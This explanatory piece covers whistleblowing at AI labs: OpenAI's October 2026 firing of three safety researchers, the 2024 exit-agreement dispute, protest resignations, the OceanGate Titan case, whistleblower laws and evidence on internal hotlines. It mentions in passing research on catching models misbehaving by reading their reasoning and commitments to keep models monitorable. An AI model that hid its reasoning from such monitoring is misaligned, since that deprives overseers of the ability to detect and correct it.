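Outside evaluators rely on a lab's employees to explain what they are looking at. Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees, two of whom had worked closely with outside organizations. The company and the three employees disagree about whether the firings were punishment for speaking up.

### The October dismissals

Tomek Korbak studied whether people can still catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning, and was METR's technical contact when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on the same investigation and on commitments between companies to keep their models monitorable. Jasmine Wang helped lead the work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing", which lab employees adopted in their July statement. These descriptions come from the open letter the three wrote,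 *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

OpenAI's first statement did not name the three people it said had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), the alleged violations included work involving an outside organization that evaluates models.

On October 8 the three published their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that they had followed the company's norms, and that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, their former colleagues could only guess what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to go ahead with its plan to embed outside auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

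OpenAI replied the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns.

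Each of the three has described the reason OpenAI gave.

| | Reason given, according to the employee | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the policies |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access and failed to remove it, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

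OpenAI hasn't published its own list of reasons for the firings. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of violations, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the problem.

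More details came out later in the month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter to Altman from twenty House Democrats. OpenAI had reportedly looked at the three researchers' personal phones and learned that they had used disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The three say they never gave outsiders confidential information, and they deny being the source of a September article in The Information about Astra's design.

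Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people use them for privacy. If nine in ten leakers use them, but so do half of innocent Signal users, finding them on someone's phone raises the chance that the person leaked from, say, 10% to only 17%. Using them could still break a company record-keeping rule, if OpenAI had one that covered personal phones.

The evidence of retaliation is weak too. All three had posted about AI risk in September, and Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. But the three themselves counted 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July statement, so the company evidently doesn't fire everyone who expresses alarm. People who work with outside evaluators are also more likely than their colleagues to hold critical views and to handle sensitive information in ways close to the limits of what the rules allow. A company that punished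 only real violations might therefore still fire a disproportionate number of critics. To settle the matter, someone independent would have to compare the messages with the policies in force when the three sent them.

### Unclear rules and real secrets

Even justified firings can deter warnings. An employee who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs over "sensitive information" can't tell which of their actions to avoid, so the safest course is to avoid all of them, including the permitted ones.

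Employees bear the consequences of a mistake, while most of the benefit of a warning goes to other people. If an employee has $2 million in unvested shares and sees a 2% chance of being fired for talking to an evaluator, the expected loss is $40,000. Few people would pay that much to clear up a question about a test.

In the made-up lab from the beginning, testers flagged 40 of the 50 faulty releases and 95 of the sound ones. If fear keeps them from raising a fifth of those flags, the lab loses 8 correct flags and 19 false alarms. If each faulty release causes a $100 million loss and each delay costs $5 million, the lab loses $800 million from the faulty releases and saves $135 million by avoiding 27 delays. Stricter enforcement would have to prevent at least $665 million in losses from leaks to break even.

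OpenAI can't let each employee decide alone which secrets to share, because leaks from an AI lab could do serious harm. A competitor that learns how a model works may save months of research, and a thief who takes the model itself can remove its safeguards. In October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

A lab can make it clearer what employees may share with evaluators. It could list the kinds of information allowed for each evaluator, name someone to answer questions about unclear cases within a day, and keep the answers in writing. An employee who followed written advice would then be safe even if the lab later changed its mind. When the lab disciplines someone over contact with an evaluator, it could give that person the reason in writing and let a board committee review the evidence. Korbak says OpenAI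 gave him nothing in writing.

OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the three say it was still developing the relevant ones during an unprecedented investigation. Both could be true if OpenAI had a clear general rule on confidentiality but no settled rule for evaluators who needed confidential information to do their job.

Keeping the reasons for a dismissal private can protect the employees as well as the company's secrets, but it leaves outsiders with little information to judge the decision. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that labs alone now decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, why that was a firing offense, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

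### Paying for silence in 2024

OpenAI had already faced a public dispute over what its employees could say. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described Microsoft's early tests of GPT-4, refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

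Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. The threat could still have silenced people, since the company had no reason to carry it out against those who signed and kept quiet.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they mostly cover illegal acts and many of the dangers the employees feared were legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticize, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected. They also asked companies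 not to punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes the aim as letting researchers raise concerns inside and outside their companies without fear of retaliation.

OpenAI whistleblowers said in July they had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission over the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The Office of Senator Schatz asked in a letter whether OpenAI followed the strict non-retaliation policy it required of its suppliers.

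OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, and by September 2026 Korbak could write on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The 2024 dispute seems to have made public criticism safer, but Korbak found out three weeks after his post that this safety did not extend to sharing information with outsiders.

### Resigning as a warning

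An employee who has given up on internal channels can resign and explain why. People tend to take this seriously because the employee has sacrificed a job. But an employee can do this only once, and after leaving loses access to the evidence and can no longer object to the next decision.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety "culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members to other groups. Within two weeks it created the board's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the three would write to in 2026. OpenAI may have created the committee in response to Leike's criticism, but it was also starting to train a new model and dealing with the dispute over its exit agreements.

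Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026. He said the leading labs were "gaming with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models. His departure had a larger political effect than Leike's. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a Semafor report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill motivated largely by the resignation. That claim comes from unnamed people close to the talks. The attack on Hugging Face, less than two months earlier, might have produced a bill without Coxon's resignation.

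David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in The Atlantic that October. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, that this approach becomes too dangerous as models grow more capable, and that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants, which have layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It had announced much of that before he left, so the reply isn't evidence that he changed anything.

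All three criticized a company's priorities or the race between labs, and none asked for a particular model to be held back. Their warnings were easy to understand but hard to test, and a lab could agree with them in general without changing a release. Confidentiality is one likely reason the warnings weren't more specific. A former employee can say that a lab is careless without revealing a secret, but usually can't publish the test results that would show it.

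### OceanGate and David Lochridge

OceanGate built the submersible Titan to carry paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 meters down. Investigators eventually examined how the company had treated David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, who had warned it about the craft. In January 2018, Lochridge inspected Titan and wrote a report listing safety problems. He wanted OceanGate to scan the carbon-fiber hull for flaws, but the company planned to rely on sensors that would detect the sound of the hull starting to fail. He thought these might give only milliseconds of warning. He also learned that the maker of the viewport had certified it to only 1,300 meters.

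OceanGate fired Lochridge within days. He complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles many whistleblower cases. OceanGate then sued him on several grounds, including disclosing confidential information, and argued that he was not an engineer and had not been hired to do engineering on Titan. He countersued for wrongful dismissal. The two sides settled that year, and he dropped his complaint before OSHA finished investigating it.

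On June 18, 2023, Titan imploded on a dive to the Titanic, killing all five people on board. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation concluded in its August 2025 report that the deaths were preventable and that OceanGate had used firings of senior staff and the threat of more to discourage people from raising safety concerns. It also criticized OSHA's slow handling of Lochridge's complaint as a missed chance for the government to intervene early.

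After finding a crack in the hull Lochridge had inspected, OceanGate scrapped it and built the one that later imploded, so his report did not identify the exact flaw that killed the passengers. But the second hull was also carbon fiber, and OceanGate never had an independent body certify the vessel. If OSHA or the Coast Guard had pursued the complaint, they could have asked about the design and the missing certification while Titan was still being tested.

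OceanGate and OpenAI both accused people who had raised safety concerns of mishandling confidential information. Investigators who could compel testimony found a practice of intimidation at OceanGate. That case shows that such an accusation can accompany retaliation, but no one has published a comparable inquiry into OpenAI's October firings that would establish whether it did there. The Federal Trade Commission has begun investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, but The Straits Times reports that the scope is unclear.

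### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws differ in whom they cover, what those people may report, and who may receive the report. A tester who meets a law's requirements on two of these points can still lose the case by failing the third.

| | California's SB 53 | European Union | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | AI employees; a 2026 version adds contractors |
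| What | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Managers, regulators and Congress |
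| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees | Set by each country, including compensation and interim relief | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

Late amendments narrowed who can claim the California protections and weakened other safeguards that critics wanted, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face might not have met that standard, but could still have reported a breach of the developer's published safety framework, which SB 53 requires the developer to follow.

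The law is stronger on the burden of proof. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Such cases are very hard for an employee to win because the employer controls most of the evidence about its motives. Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that the warning contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The EU similarly presumes that a punishment following a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

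Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower protections have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for such reports in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange encrypted messages with the office afterward. A tester in San Francisco could use the tool, but would probably struggle to get a European court to overturn a dismissal in California.

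The United States has no single federal law protecting whistleblowers at private companies, and most state laws protect only people who report illegal acts. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the federal proposals, partly because it would protect employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law, and would stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. The bill was still a proposal when they wrote in August.

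A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, that could suspend SB 53's whistleblower protections along with the rest of the law.

None of these measures clearly protects an employee who talks to an outside evaluator such as METR, because an evaluator is neither a manager nor a public authority. Korbak was probably the kind of employee SB 53 covers, but the law doesn't list METR among those who may receive a warning. Lawmakers could add evaluators that meet standards for security and independence to the list. Until they do, an employee who finds that a lab has misled its evaluator would be safer telling the attorney general than telling the evaluator.

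### Do internal reporting systems work?

Protection from dismissal does little good if nobody acts on the report. Companies also tend to worry that easy reporting will produce complaints that someone later uses against them in court. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested this in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), using more than a million reports from about a thousand publicly traded American companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines and reporting websites for employers.

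Companies whose employees used internal reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements in the following years. In their 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review, Stubben and Welch reported that a company one standard deviation above average in use of its system had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20% less in total settlements over three years.

The study was observational, though it adjusted for differences between the companies. A well-run company may both encourage reports and treat its customers and staff better, in which case the reports wouldn't be the reason for the fewer lawsuits. But companies with more wrongdoing should get more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide some of the benefit of reporting. All the companies were already NAVEX customers, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a company first sets up a reporting system.

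Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the dangers that matter most at an AI lab. Most reports to corporate hotlines concern personnel problems such as harassment, and resolving them early can prevent a lawsuit. A warning that a model might help someone build a weapon is much rarer, and nobody can sue over a disaster that hasn't happened. The study is good evidence that more reports don't mean more legal trouble, but weak evidence that a hotline would change a release decision.

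Labs have reason not to treat a small number of safety reports as a good sign, because research on organizational silence found that employees collectively stay quiet when they expect punishment or think nothing will change. A lab could publish how many safety reports it receives each year, how many it confirms, how long it takes to answer them, and how many of the people who made them still work there two years later. If reports fell sharply after a well-publicized dismissal while testers kept finding as many faults as before, fear would be a more likely explanation than safer models.
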